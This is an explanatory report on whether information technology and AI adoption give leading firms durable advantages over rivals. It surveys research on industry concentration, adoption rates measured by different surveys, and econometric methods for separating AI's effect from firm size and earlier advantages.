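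The healthcare company Baxter bought American Hospital Supply, which ran the electronic ordering system ASAP, in 1985. *Beyond Business Process Redesign*, an analysis of ASAP's history, leaves open whether the system's early success had prepared Baxter for the 1990s. In Vivo's *Baxter's New Look* reports that the enlarged supply business did little to help Baxter grow, and that by the end of the 1990s Baxter had shed almost everything it acquired in the deal. By then the rival distributor Owens & Minor was also exchanging data with hospitals electronically.

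So the ordering system may have helped its owner for two decades or more, but it gave Baxter no lasting lead in hospital supplies. The system's contribution is hard to isolate, because American Hospital Supply also had a strong distribution network and a very broad range of products. Baxter's exit doesn't prove that the system had lost its value, since a business can keep its software when it changes owners.

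These two systems are also a poor guide to how the typical firm that built its own system fared, because they became famous for having worked. *Strategies for Electronic Integration* lists them among a handful of popular examples from a time when systematic research was only beginning.

### Did business software make leaders safer?

Studies of large numbers of firms avoid that problem, but they seem at first to contradict one another. In *Scale without mass*, Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues (2007) used case studies and statistical evidence to examine the US economy after productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s. They argued that IT let a firm copy an improved process quickly across the organisation, which raised its market share and market value as well as its productivity. The pharmacy chain CVS, for example, used IT to introduce one digital process in 4,000 shops. In a 2008 Harvard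 Business Review article, McAfee and Brynjolfsson reported that performance gaps had widened in IT-heavy industries and that turnover among competitors had become faster. On this account, a firm could pull ahead quickly but could also be overtaken quickly by another firm with a better process.

James Bessen's research suggests that industry leaders' positions have become more secure. *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen 2017) examined the rise in US industry concentration since 1980 and found that proprietary IT accounted for much of it. A correlation alone would not show that IT raised concentration, because large firms may simply buy more computers. Bessen therefore used an instrumental variable, something that shifts the use of a technology but affects the outcome only through that technology. His instrument was the share of an industry's employees who work sitting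 down. Desk workers are more likely to use computers, so industries with many of them tended to adopt IT earlier and more heavily. The method fails if those industries became more concentrated for another reason, such as the bank mergers that followed deregulation.

*Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) offers similar evidence from turnover among industry leaders. The researchers found that displacement of leaders rose for several decades after 1970 but has fallen since 2000. According to Michel's summary of a later version, they also counted how often lower-ranked firms leapt into the top four. They estimated how each type of investment contributed to firms' output, and found that leaders' spending on software and research accounted for much of the decline in displacement. Takeovers did not match the timing of the decline well, because acquisitions by top-four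 firms had peaked in the mid-1990s. The researchers found no relation between lobbying and whether leaders kept their positions.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech* quotes Bessen's estimate that US companies outside the software business spend more than $240 billion a year on internal software, up from $19 billion in 1985. The top four firms in each industry have raised their spending on their own software eightfold since 2000, far more than the firms just below them. Bessen and colleagues think the software caused much of the fall in displacement. Some of the link could instead arise because firms that expect to stay large invest more in software, since they can spread the cost of a new system over more sales.

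A third group of studies measured firm size. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, followed about 5,000 firms in US Census data and found that sales and market concentration rose with IT investment, while employment responded less clearly. In a later presentation of the work, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2025) explained that they related a firm's size to its IT spending per worker in the same year and the year before, controlling for its other investment and for permanent differences between firms. They also used Bessen's measure of sedentary work and compared whole industries between 2004 and 2013. Concentration rose faster in industries that increased their IT investment faster.

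Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang estimate that each extra $60 of IT spending per worker raised a firm's revenue by $1 million and its workforce by two employees, on average. At a firm with 2,000 workers, that is $120,000 of spending alongside $1 million of extra sales, which suggests that other changes came with the computers. The sales gain grew with firm size and was statistically clear only among larger firms. Some of the comparisons span five years, so the gain was not just a one-year jump. But the study measures firm size, which doesn't show whether the firms that grew became harder to overtake.

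The table sets these findings beside Bennett's two measures of persistence.

| Work | Period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee and Brynjolfsson | From the mid-1990s | Performance gaps and turnover in IT-heavy industries | Both rose |
| Bessen and colleagues | From 1970 | Displacement of industry leaders | Rose until 2000, then fell |
| Bennett | From the 1970s | Chance of staying in the top ranks for another year | Rose throughout |
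| Bennett | From the 1970s | Link between one year's performance and the next | Peaked in the mid-1980s, fell until about 2000, then recovered |
| Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues | 2004 to 2013 | Firm size and concentration | Both rose with IT |

The periods studied explain much of the difference. McAfee and Brynjolfsson were writing in 2007 and 2008 about a change that began in the mid-1990s, so part of the turnover they observed came before displacement started to fall. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon also find a break around 2000. They describe the concentration of the 1990s as mostly efficient, with tougher price competition and more productive leaders, and the years after 2000 as having entrenched leaders, higher prices and weaker productivity growth. The effect of IT on firm size may have changed too. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, a 1994 study that Brynjolfsson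 co-wrote, found broad evidence that IT had helped to shift activity towards smaller firms since 1975.

The choice of measure explains much of the rest. Bennett found that persistence had weakened mainly among firms at the bottom of the performance rankings, so an average across all firms can show more upheaval while the leaders become safer. Rankings by profit also change more than rankings by sales, since a company can have a few terrible years for profit and still sell more than anyone else in its industry. The Financial Times' *Superstar companies also feel the threat of disruption* reports research by the McKinsey Global Institute in which about half of the companies in the top tenth dropped out of it in each business cycle, and 40% of those fell to the bottom tenth.

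Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the largest US companies' share of sales and assets had risen persistently for a century, and had risen most in industries that invested more heavily in research and IT. That century includes the decades before 2000 in which leaders were becoming easier to displace. The growth in concentration that Brynjolfsson, Jin and their co-authors found therefore doesn't show whether leaders became more or less secure.

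In *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*, Bessen (2023) attributes the turning point to the type of software. He argues that personal computers and the internet, which any firm could buy, helped newcomers displace leaders, while large firms' internal systems now have the opposite effect. This fits the timing and the leaders' spending. But the shift to proprietary software happened at about the same time as the rise in barriers to entry that Covarrubias and his co-authors blame, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson, Jin and their co-authors counted all IT spending, including equipment that anyone can buy, and still found that the sales gains went mainly to larger firms, so size seems to help a firm benefit from IT whether or not it owns the software.

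Most of the contradiction between the findings comes from differences in the periods they cover and what they measure. Proprietary software is a plausible reason that leading firms' positions have been more secure since 2000, but the evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence that their positions became more secure.

That security has lasted long enough for rivals to respond, but many have not tried. Bessen and Wang (2024) found in US Census data that a few hundred firms dominate the growth in spending on software, research and advertising. Most others, including some large ones, regularly invest little in software and research. Firms also invest less in innovation when their rivals invest more, perhaps because a rival's new system can make theirs obsolete before they recover its cost. In the gap equation, this is the case in which B never adopts, so it offers little evidence of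 how quickly A's lead would have faded if B had built something as good.

### How AI compares

AI most resembles electrification in the other changes firms must make to benefit from it. An insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot and changes nothing else has done roughly what the Taftville mill did, and the larger gain may require a new claims process. Reorganizing can also hurt performance before it helps, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. AI vendors spare small firms the cost of building their own models, much as power companies spared them the cost of generating their own electricity.

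AI is spreading faster than electric motors did, though. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses using AI made $47,000 more in a year, JPMorganChase finds*, reports that the share of small businesses using AI rose from 5.2% in January 2023 to 17.7% at the end of 2025. Electric motors took from 1899 to 1909 to rise from under 5% of factory drive capacity to 25%. This comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a business with one cheap subscription counts as an adopter, whereas a factory with one small motor added almost nothing to the national total. Still, a firm can replace its software without constructing a new building, so the slowest rivals need not take as long as those that lagged until the 1960s with electric motors.

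SABRE's first lead is a fair model for a lead built on tools bought from vendors. Its second lead is a model for fewer firms, because most firms that use AI do not have American's control over what customers see. A retailer or travel company whose AI assistant recommends products could favour its own, as American did, and competitors could not undo that by buying a better model.

The proprietary systems in Bessen's research look closest to proprietary AI, because both cost a lot to build and little to extend to another branch. AI could weaken the leaders' advantage by writing software, since smaller firms could then afford custom systems. But Bessen and Wang found that the gap in investment widened even as the price of software and other intangible assets fell, so cheaper tools may not be enough to close it. A vendor's model may also improve so quickly that it overtakes a system that a leader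 spent years building, while owners of rebuilt factories hardly faced that risk.

Electrification is least useful as a guide to leads that grow as a firm collects more customer data. Electric motors did not run better when their owners had more customers, so their history can't show whether such leads would fade in the same way.

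## Which firms adopt AI first and use it most?

It matters which firms adopted AI first because they may already have been ahead of their rivals. The main count of US adopters comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys a rotating sample of 1.2 million employers. In its latest figures, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 25.0% of businesses used AI in late 2026, and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months.

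The rate was 3.7% in September 2023, but part of the rise since then comes from a change in the survey question. The bureau used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which could leave out an insurer whose clerks only use a chatbot to draft emails. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the measured rate jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The wording changed again on 19 October 2026. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison 2026), an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this was formerly called AI. The 25.0% figure probably comes from the new wording, so small recent movements are hard to interpret.

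### Why adoption rates range from 25% to almost 90%

Other counts are much higher. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a customer as an adopter if it pays for an AI product during the month. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey that asks individuals about their own work. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey that asks respondents about their organisations.

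| Source | Whose use it covers | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | US employers of all sizes | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Survey of individuals, November 2025 | US individuals | Use of generative AI for work | 41% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses that pay through Ramp | A payment for AI that month | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use by the firm | 69% |
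| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Much of the variation in AI adoption estimates comes from differences in which firms are sampled. The Census rate counts every firm equally, and most US firms are small. In McKinsey's survey, 36% of respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp's figure covers only its own customers, although the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's figure as the share of all businesses.

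Measured AI adoption can be much higher when firms are weighted by employment. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 responses to a longer Census questionnaire. They found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of the workers. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, found a similar pattern for older kinds of AI. In a 2018 survey, fewer than 6% of US firms used machine learning or related technologies, but the rate was 18% when firms were weighted by employment.

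Adoption does not rise steadily with size, though. In Willison's averages for the six surveys up to early October 2026, the rate was 23.3% among firms with one to four employees, 21.1% among those with five to nine, and 40.7% among those with at least 250. All these figures come from businesses that chose to answer, and only about 10% answered the longer questionnaire.

### The companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise

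*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links OpenAI's customer records to the financial records of US public companies. It covers accounts opened between January 2024 and March 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chatbot that employers buy and manage for their staff. The sample has 417 adopters and 11,784 companies without an Enterprise account. The study did not pair each adopter with a similar non-adopter, and the two groups were very different.

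| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million | 10.9 |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 | 6.9 |
| Total assets | $4,394 million | $668 million | 6.6 |
| Research and development (R&D) spending | $113 million | $10 million | 11.4 |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million | 15.8 |

Some adopters already had ChatGPT Enterprise for part of 2024, but a few months of use can't explain a tenfold difference in revenue. Chatterji and colleagues also related adoption in 2024 and 2025 to each company's figures from the year before, so that the figures predated adoption. Companies in the top 5% by revenue for their industry and year were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest, a large difference in a sample where adopters make up 3.4% of companies. The true share of public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise is probably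 higher, because OpenAI included only a random sample of the adopters to protect commercial information.

Size predicted AI adoption more strongly than productivity did. Among otherwise similar companies, those with twice as many employees were 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points more likely to adopt AI, while those with twice the revenue per employee were 0.3 to 0.6 points more likely.

The researchers then looked at what companies had spent on intangibles, meaning assets such as knowledge and software that have no physical form. One of their measures was selling, general and administrative spending, which covers most of the cost of running a business apart from making its products. Economists often use it as a rough stand-in for organization capital because it includes things like training and management, but it also includes advertising and office rent. Chatterji and colleagues added up each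 company's past spending and wrote off a fifth of the total every year:

stock this year = 0.8 × stock last year + spending this year

A company that spends $10 million every year ends up with a stock of $50 million. The stocks are from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so using ChatGPT could not have raised them. A company with twice the administrative stock per employee was about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt. Stocks of R&D and software also predicted adoption.

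Chatterji and colleagues call the link between administrative spending and AI adoption the strongest and most robust of the three. It is the largest for a given percentage difference in the stock, but it halved and was no longer statistically significant when they excluded technology and research-heavy sectors. The R&D link shrank less and remained significant. It may partly reflect a difference between companies that do some research and those that do none. In the full sample, a company with an R&D stock of $10,000 per employee was an estimated 4 percentage points, or slightly less, more likely to adopt AI than one with none.

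All five authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors, and the company benefits if successful firms appear to prefer its product. The study covers only one product, so a "non-adopter" may use Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or a system it built itself. If those companies also tend to be large, the study understates how much users of AI differ from non-users. But the study also excludes companies that had bought another OpenAI product, such as ChatGPT Business, but not Enterprise. Smaller companies may well prefer those products, so the study may exaggerate how much size matters for whether a company uses AI.

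### Remote work and later AI use

Earlier technology may also make AI easier to adopt. In the 2024 version of their study, McElheran and colleagues found that firms using AI in 2018 relied more on digitised information and cloud computing. But that correlation could mean some managers like new technology. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) tried to isolate the effect of one earlier change, the move to remote work during the pandemic.

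Schubert measured a firm's remote work by the share of its US job adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered it, and its AI adoption by the share in 2023 and 2024 that mentioned generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. His instrumental variable for remote work was pressure from other employers. For example, an insurer that recruits where other firms are likely to offer remote work has to offer more of it too, whether or not its managers like technology.

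He estimates that a 10 percentage point increase in remote hiring raised the share of job adverts mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points. When he compared occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points. Firms that hired more remote workers also began to seek more technical and managerial skills, and firms with those skills turned to generative AI more readily. In calls with investors, executives linked remote work to spending on data systems, cloud access and security, which they also mentioned when discussing AI.

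The instrument would give misleading results if employers in places with a lot of remote work adopted AI sooner for other reasons, such as a larger supply of engineers. Schubert controlled for each firm's industry and its technical hiring before the pandemic. He also got similar results when he used long commutes as the source of pressure and when he compared jobs within the same metropolitan area. Job adverts show only what a firm wants from new staff, so they miss existing employees who start using chatbots without telling anyone.

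Schubert expects such sequences of technologies to create persistent productivity gaps, because each one prepares a firm for the next. In the gap equation, the better-prepared firm would get a new head start with every technology, much as McFarlan and Nolan argued about computing. His data end in September 2024 and do not include productivity, so they support only the first step of the argument, that one technology prepares a firm for the next. The effect was also much larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office, which Schubert takes as a sign that remote work had gone badly there. This suggests a different explanation, that those firms may have turned to AI to fix a problem rather than to build on a strength.

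### How much adopters use AI

Larger companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but Chatterji and colleagues found that larger adopters had fewer messages, fewer weekly users and less generated text per employee. The number of messages per active user hardly varied with company size, so the difference came from a smaller share of employees using the tool. The researchers estimate that a company with ten times the staff of another had roughly 8 to 11 fewer weekly users per 100 employees.

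A large company may have more staff in warehouses or shops, or may have started with a trial in one department. It may also use AI that the study could not measure. For example, if a bank connects OpenAI's model directly to its own claims or payments software, that use does not count as ChatGPT Enterprise activity. So the result doesn't prove that large companies use less AI per employee overall.

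Chatterji and colleagues also divided adopters into heavy and light users. Heavy users had higher revenue and market value per employee than other companies of similar size in the same industry, while light users looked more like non-adopters. These were 2025 figures, so they don't show whether heavy use came before or after the higher revenue and market value. The researchers found no clear link between revenue per employee the year before and later AI use.

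Use can grow quickly after adoption. ChatGPT's text output for companies that had adopted it by June 2025 roughly quadrupled by March 2026. Use began growing faster among early and late adopters at the same time in early 2026, which suggests that both improvements available to every customer and a company's own experience mattered.

The Census questionnaire asked about 15 business functions, and Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer. Adopters most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses, so most adopters had not yet used AI to make or deliver their products.

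Workers used AI for their own tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, so some employees were evidently using it where the firm had not adopted it. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Two thirds of adopters said AI only helped people with their tasks and did not replace any tasks or create new ones. An insurer with a few chatbot licences is a much more typical adopter than one that has rebuilt its claims process.

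Even when a firm buys AI for everyone, staff may take a long time to start using it. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) describes research by Chen and Stratton on 100,000 software engineers at 500 firms. Eighteen months after a firm adopted AI coding tools, only about half of its engineers had started using them.

### The $7,400 employee

In Ramp's index for July 2026, monthly spending on AI of all kinds is $7,400 per employee among the heaviest users and $12 at the typical firm. These figures are widely repeated as spending on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to TechInformed, they cover subscriptions to language models and coding agents, payments for direct access to models, and rented computing power. Ramp's own researchers doubt that autonomous agents account for much of the total. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026)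 reports that businesses' AI use falls sharply at weekends, as it would if people were still directing most of the work.

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* ranks firms by AI spending per employee, and the median firm in the top 1% spends $7,400 per employee a month. A start-up with five engineers and a large bill for rented chips could easily qualify for that group, so its median, almost $89,000 per employee a year, is a poor guide to what an ordinary insurer or retailer spends. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* puts spending in the top 10% at roughly $650 per employee a month, which is still 54 times the median of $11.95. By September, Ramp's figures had risen to $9,568 for the top 1% and $15.70 for the median firm paying for AI, so the top 1% still spent a little over 600 times as much per employee as the median firm.

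The Atlanta Fed (2026) found a smaller gap when it surveyed firms about their AI spending plans for all of 2026. More than half expected to spend $200 or less per employee, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. This fourteenfold gap is probably closer to the difference between established competitors, although it also compares firms in different industries.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of use, because prices change. Fortune (2026) reports that businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in March, but only 68 cents by September. The same budget then bought about 70% more tokens. A firm that negotiates well or picks cheaper models can also spend less than a rival and still use more AI.

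### Differences between industries and within them

AI use varies widely between industries. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives rates for May 2026 of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. By December, the rate was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These differences matter less here than differences within industries, because a bank doesn't gain a lead over its competitors by using more AI than a grocer.

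Physical capital also seems to matter mainly between industries rather than between direct competitors. Chatterji and colleagues found that, within broad industry groups, companies with more buildings and equipment per employee were less likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. That link almost vanished when they compared companies within much narrower industries.

The link between company size and AI adoption was slightly stronger within the narrow industries than within the broad ones, so larger companies were more likely to adopt AI than their smaller close competitors. The link between revenue per employee and adoption was weaker and less certain within the narrow industries. Earlier spending on intangibles also predicted adoption within industries, but Chatterji and colleagues tested this only within the broad groups, which put banks and insurers together.

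McElheran and colleagues found that younger firms were more likely to use AI in 2018 than older firms of the same size in the same industry. Yotzov and colleagues also report higher use among younger firms, though not specifically within industries.

Bonney and colleagues found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI at the start of 2026, so researchers can compare adopters with non-adopters that are also very large. Within the same broad industry, the largest company was the most likely to have bought ChatGPT Enterprise, but a smaller competitor that bought it typically had a larger share of its staff using it.

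## How can AI's effect be separated from size and earlier advantages?

Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and better prepared than their rivals before they start. Because of this tendency, which economists call selection, part of any gap that appears after adoption would have appeared without AI.

| Yearly sales growth | Before A adopts | After A adopts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 10% | +3 points |
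| B | 4% | 3% | −1 point |
| Gap | 3 points | 7 points | +4 points |

The raw gap after adoption is 7 points, but A was already growing 3 points faster. Difference-in-differences removes that earlier lead by comparing how the two firms changed over the same period:

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = (10 − 7) − (3 − 4) = 4 points

This is AI's effect on A only if A's growth would have changed by the same amount as B's without AI, an assumption known as parallel trends. If a weak housing market slowed all insurers by 1 point, A would have grown 6% without AI, so AI added 4 points. If B instead slowed because A's quicker service drew away B's customers, A would have stayed at 7% and B at 4% without AI, so AI raised A's growth by 3 points and cut B's by 1.

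B's loss belongs in a measure of divergence, because the two rivals are moving apart by 4 points a year more than before. But adding that loss to AI's effect on A would double-count the customers A won from B, who are already included in A's own 3 points.

Data on A and B alone can't show why B slowed. A third insurer, C, can help if it sells in a region where A doesn't compete. If C grew 5% a year before and after, there was probably no general slowdown, and comparing A with C gives an effect of 3 points. If C also slowed by 1 point, the estimated effect is 4 points. *Valid Tests and Confidence Intervals in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) lists "no spillovers" among its assumptions, meaning one firm's adoption doesn't affect another's results. Direct competitors are the most likely to violate that assumption.

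### Adjusting for what a firm was like before

A regression with controls estimates AI's effect while allowing for other differences between firms:

growth after adoption = AI's effect × adoption + a × earlier size + b × earlier growth + industry average + unexplained remainder

The values of a and b come from the data on all the firms. Suppose A and B are the same size, and that each extra point of earlier growth goes with, on average, half a point of extra growth later. A's earlier 3-point lead then predicts a later lead of 1.5 points, so the regression's estimate of AI's effect is the other 5.5 of the 7 points. The difference-in-differences estimate was only 4 points because it subtracted the whole 3-point lead, on the assumption that all of it would continue. The choice between the two estimates depends on how long A's earlier advantage would have lasted without AI.

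Controlling for size, past growth and industry isolates AI's effect if firms alike in these respects differ in adoption only for reasons unrelated to their later growth. If adding another sensible control changes the result a lot, that suggests other differences between firms may still be distorting it. *Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) describes a study of OECD countries in which firms using AI had 4% to 15% higher labour productivity, but the link weakened once the study accounted for other digital technology. Controls should also be measured before adoption. If AI made a firm bigger, comparing it with firms of its new size would hide part of AI's effect.

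Firm fixed effects compare each firm with its own average instead of with other firms' levels:

(result this year − firm's average result) = AI's effect × (AI use this year − firm's average AI use) + whatever affected all firms that year + unexplained remainder

This removes every advantage that stays constant, including ones nobody can measure, such as a good location. If researchers measure yearly growth, it removes A's steady 3-point lead and gives the same 4 points as before. If they measure the level of sales, it removes A's larger starting size but not its faster growth. Suppose AI had no effect and A kept growing 7% a year while B grew 4%. A's sales relative to B's would still average about 12% higher in the four years after adoption than in the four years before, and researchers would wrongly credit AI with that 12%. They should suspect this error if the adopter was already growing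 faster before it adopted AI.

Long differences compare two distant years and ignore the path between them. Babina and colleagues used this approach for 2010 to 2018:

change in sales = AI's effect × change in the share of AI-skilled staff + controls from 2010 + unexplained remainder

Comparing 2010 with 2018 suits a technology that firms build up slowly, because the gains can arrive in any year between the two. The comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect if something else raised both sales and AI hiring over those eight years, or if the growth came first and paid for the AI. The two end years can't show which came first, as yearly data can, or whether a lead was growing or shrinking in 2018.

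Long differences also require each firm to exist in both years, so failed firms drop out of the sample. Suppose ten insurers with sales of $100 million each adopt AI. Eight grow to $120 million and two close. Ten other insurers don't adopt, and each grows to $105 million. Among the survivors, adopters grew 20% and non-adopters 5%. But if researchers count the closed firms' sales as zero, the adopters' total sales fell 4%.

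Estimates of the gap between rivals can also be too low if AI drives the weakest non-adopters out of business, because the widest gaps then disappear from the data. Researchers can check whether adopters and non-adopters leave the data at different rates, and whether they closed or were sold to another firm. Usage data can similarly omit firms that stopped using AI. For their analysis of which staff used ChatGPT Enterprise, Chatterji and colleagues kept only organisations with an active account six months after adoption, which leaves out any that had already given it up.

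### Finding or building a better comparison

Matching looks for a non-adopter that resembled A before A adopted:

AI's effect = average of (adopter's growth − growth of its most similar non-adopter)

B is a poor match for A because it was growing more slowly. A better match would be an insurer of the same size that was also growing 7% and had as much cash and similar computer systems. Unlike a regression, matching doesn't require researchers to guess the shape of the relationship between, say, size and growth. But matching still assumes that nothing unmeasured influenced both adoption and later growth. That is hard to be sure of, since two firms alike in every way would presumably have made the same decision about AI.

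Matching works poorly when adopters have no close counterparts, as may be true of the largest companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise. Firms can also match by chance. If B usually grows 4% a year but grew 7% in one lucky year, it looks like A in that year's data. When B falls back to 4%, the estimate wrongly credits AI with the 3-point difference in growth. Matching on several years of growth reduces this problem. The firm most similar to A is also often its closest competitor, so the estimate can include business that firm lost to A.

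If no single firm resembles A, researchers can combine several into a synthetic control:

AI's effect = A's result − weighted average of non-adopters, with weights that reproduce A's past

Suppose insurer D grew 9% a year and insurer E grew 5%, and neither competes with A. An equal mix of D and E grew 7% a year, the same as A. If A grows 10% a year after adopting AI while the mix still grows 7%, AI's effect is 3 percentage points. This assumes that without AI, A would have kept growing at the same rate as the mix.

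A poor fit before adoption shows that the method has failed. If A was the fastest-growing insurer in the country, no average of slower firms can reproduce its record. When there are many adopters, *Synthetic Controls with Staggered Adoption* (2019) measures the fit both for each adopter and for the adopters' average. The average alone can mislead, because if one stand-in grew 2 points too fast and another grew 2 points too slowly, the errors cancel.

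### The years around adoption

An event study lines up firms by their adoption date and measures the gap in every year before and after it:

effect after k years = (adopters' change since the year before adoption) − (change at firms yet to adopt)

The sales gap between A and B widens by about 3 points a year before adoption and 7 points a year afterwards. B is a bad stand-in for A because the gap was already widening before adoption. When A is compared with the mix of D and E instead, the gap stays at zero before adoption and then widens by 3 points a year.

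A steady gap between adopters and non-adopters before adoption is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the comparison is fair, because a few years of noisy data can hide a trend. Firms may also change before the official adoption date, for example by reorganising a department while they wait for the software, so researchers have to decide how much early response to allow for.

Something else that happens in the year of adoption may also affect growth. Suppose A wins a contract that will raise its sales for three years and spends part of the first payment on AI. A's growth is flat until it adopts AI, then jumps because of the contract. *Large-Sample Properties of the Synthetic Control Method under Selection on Unobservables* (2023) uses the term "dynamic selection" for adoption that depends on past results. This is a serious concern with AI because Babina and colleagues found that AI investment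 grew more at firms that were already larger and had more cash. Matching firms on cash and recent profit helps, but it can't account for a contract that only A's managers know about.

Selection can also make AI look less useful than it is. In Germany, Czarnitzki and colleagues found that firms under threat from new competitors were 2.7 percentage points more likely to adopt AI. If those firms were about to lose sales, AI might have reduced the decline without producing growth.

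### Late adopters as controls

Comparisons between rivals can also mislead when the firms adopt AI in different years. Suppose AI raises a firm's productivity by 2% in each of the first few years of use, and firm A adopts it in 2023 and firm B in 2025. In 2025, both firms gain 2% from AI, so a researcher who compares B's gain with A's finds no effect. If A instead gains 3% that year because its staff have become better at using AI, the same comparison makes AI look harmful to B.

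A regression with fixed effects for firms and years can make such comparisons without the researcher noticing. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that this regression is more likely to give negative weights to early adopters and to later years, when most firms have adopted. With a negative weight, a larger gain at an early adopter lowers the estimated effect of AI. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) explains that the regression can give too much weight to short-term effects and too little to long-term ones, and that the estimate can be positive even if every true effect is negative. Underweighting long-term effects is especially damaging here, because a lasting lead would show up in them.

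In a three-period example, *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021) finds that the effect on early adopters in the last period gets a negative weight if late adopters outnumber firms that never adopt. Late adopters probably do outnumber those firms in any industry where most firms eventually use AI.

The usual remedy is to compare each group of adopters only with firms that haven't adopted yet, but the number of those firms shrinks over time. *Trading-off Bias and Variance* (2021) gives an example with 50 units over five periods, in which ten adopt in each period from the second to the fifth and ten never do. The earliest adopters can be compared with 40 units in the second period but only ten in the fifth. Long-run effects are therefore the hardest to estimate, and the few firms still without AI may be unusual in other ways.

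Comparing A with B is still reasonable after B adopts AI. B's results are then a poor estimate of how A would have done without AI, but the gap that remains between the two firms is what we mean by lasting divergence.

### Pushes from outside and lotteries

An instrumental variable, like those that Bessen and Schubert used, can get around selection. Suppose a government subsidises AI in half of its counties, which it picks without regard to how firms there are doing. In the subsidised counties 50% of firms adopt and average growth is 5.6%. In the others 30% adopt and average growth is 5.0%. Then

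AI's effect = difference in growth ÷ difference in adoption = 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 points

This estimate covers only the firms that adopted AI because of the subsidy, which were one in five firms in the subsidised counties. It leaves out firms like A that would have adopted anyway, and firms that wouldn't adopt even with the subsidy. If the subsidy mainly attracts small latecomers, the estimate measures what they gain from AI, which may be quite different from what the leader gained.

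The subsidy must affect firms' growth only through AI adoption. If firms can also spend it on ordinary computers, the estimated effect of AI will include the benefits of those computers. Researchers can look for other influences by checking whether the subsidised counties were already growing faster before the subsidy began. The subsidy must also raise adoption substantially. If it raised adoption only from 30% to 31%, a chance difference of 0.1 percentage points in growth would produce an estimated effect of 10 points. Instead of a subsidy, Babina and colleagues used firms' earlier hiring links to universities strong in AI research as their instrument. A skills shortage that keeps some firms from adopting AI could also serve as an instrument.

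Random assignment deals with selection most directly, because a lottery decides who gets AI:

AI's effect = average result of firms that won − average result of firms that lost

The lottery can also decide when each firm adopts. Athey and Imbens (2018) show in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that if adoption dates are random, ordinary difference-in-differences gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average effect. The comparison still weakens if firms don't follow their assignment, for example when firms that lose the lottery buy AI themselves, or if more firms drop out of one group than the other.

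Even if a lottery decides which firm gets AI, A can still take B's customers. To measure this effect, researchers could randomly assign whole markets, giving AI to one firm in some and to none in others. In the markets without AI, firms like A would grow 7% and firms like B 4%. In the markets where A has AI, A would grow 10% and B 3%. Comparing each with similar firms in the markets without AI would show that AI raised A's growth by 3 points and lowered B's by 1. Many experiments have instead given AI to individual workers, and Czarnitzki and colleagues caution that gains on particular tasks are hard to translate into gains for a whole firm.

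### What firms buy together with AI

Even a well-chosen comparison firm can't isolate AI's effect if the adopting firm changed several things at once. Czarnitzki and colleagues report that firms adopting AI almost always also use tools such as cloud computing, business software and large-scale data analysis. A new chief executive might buy AI, replace the sales team and close weak branches in the same year. Fixed effects can't remove the new chief executive's influence, because it began at the same time as the firm's use of AI.

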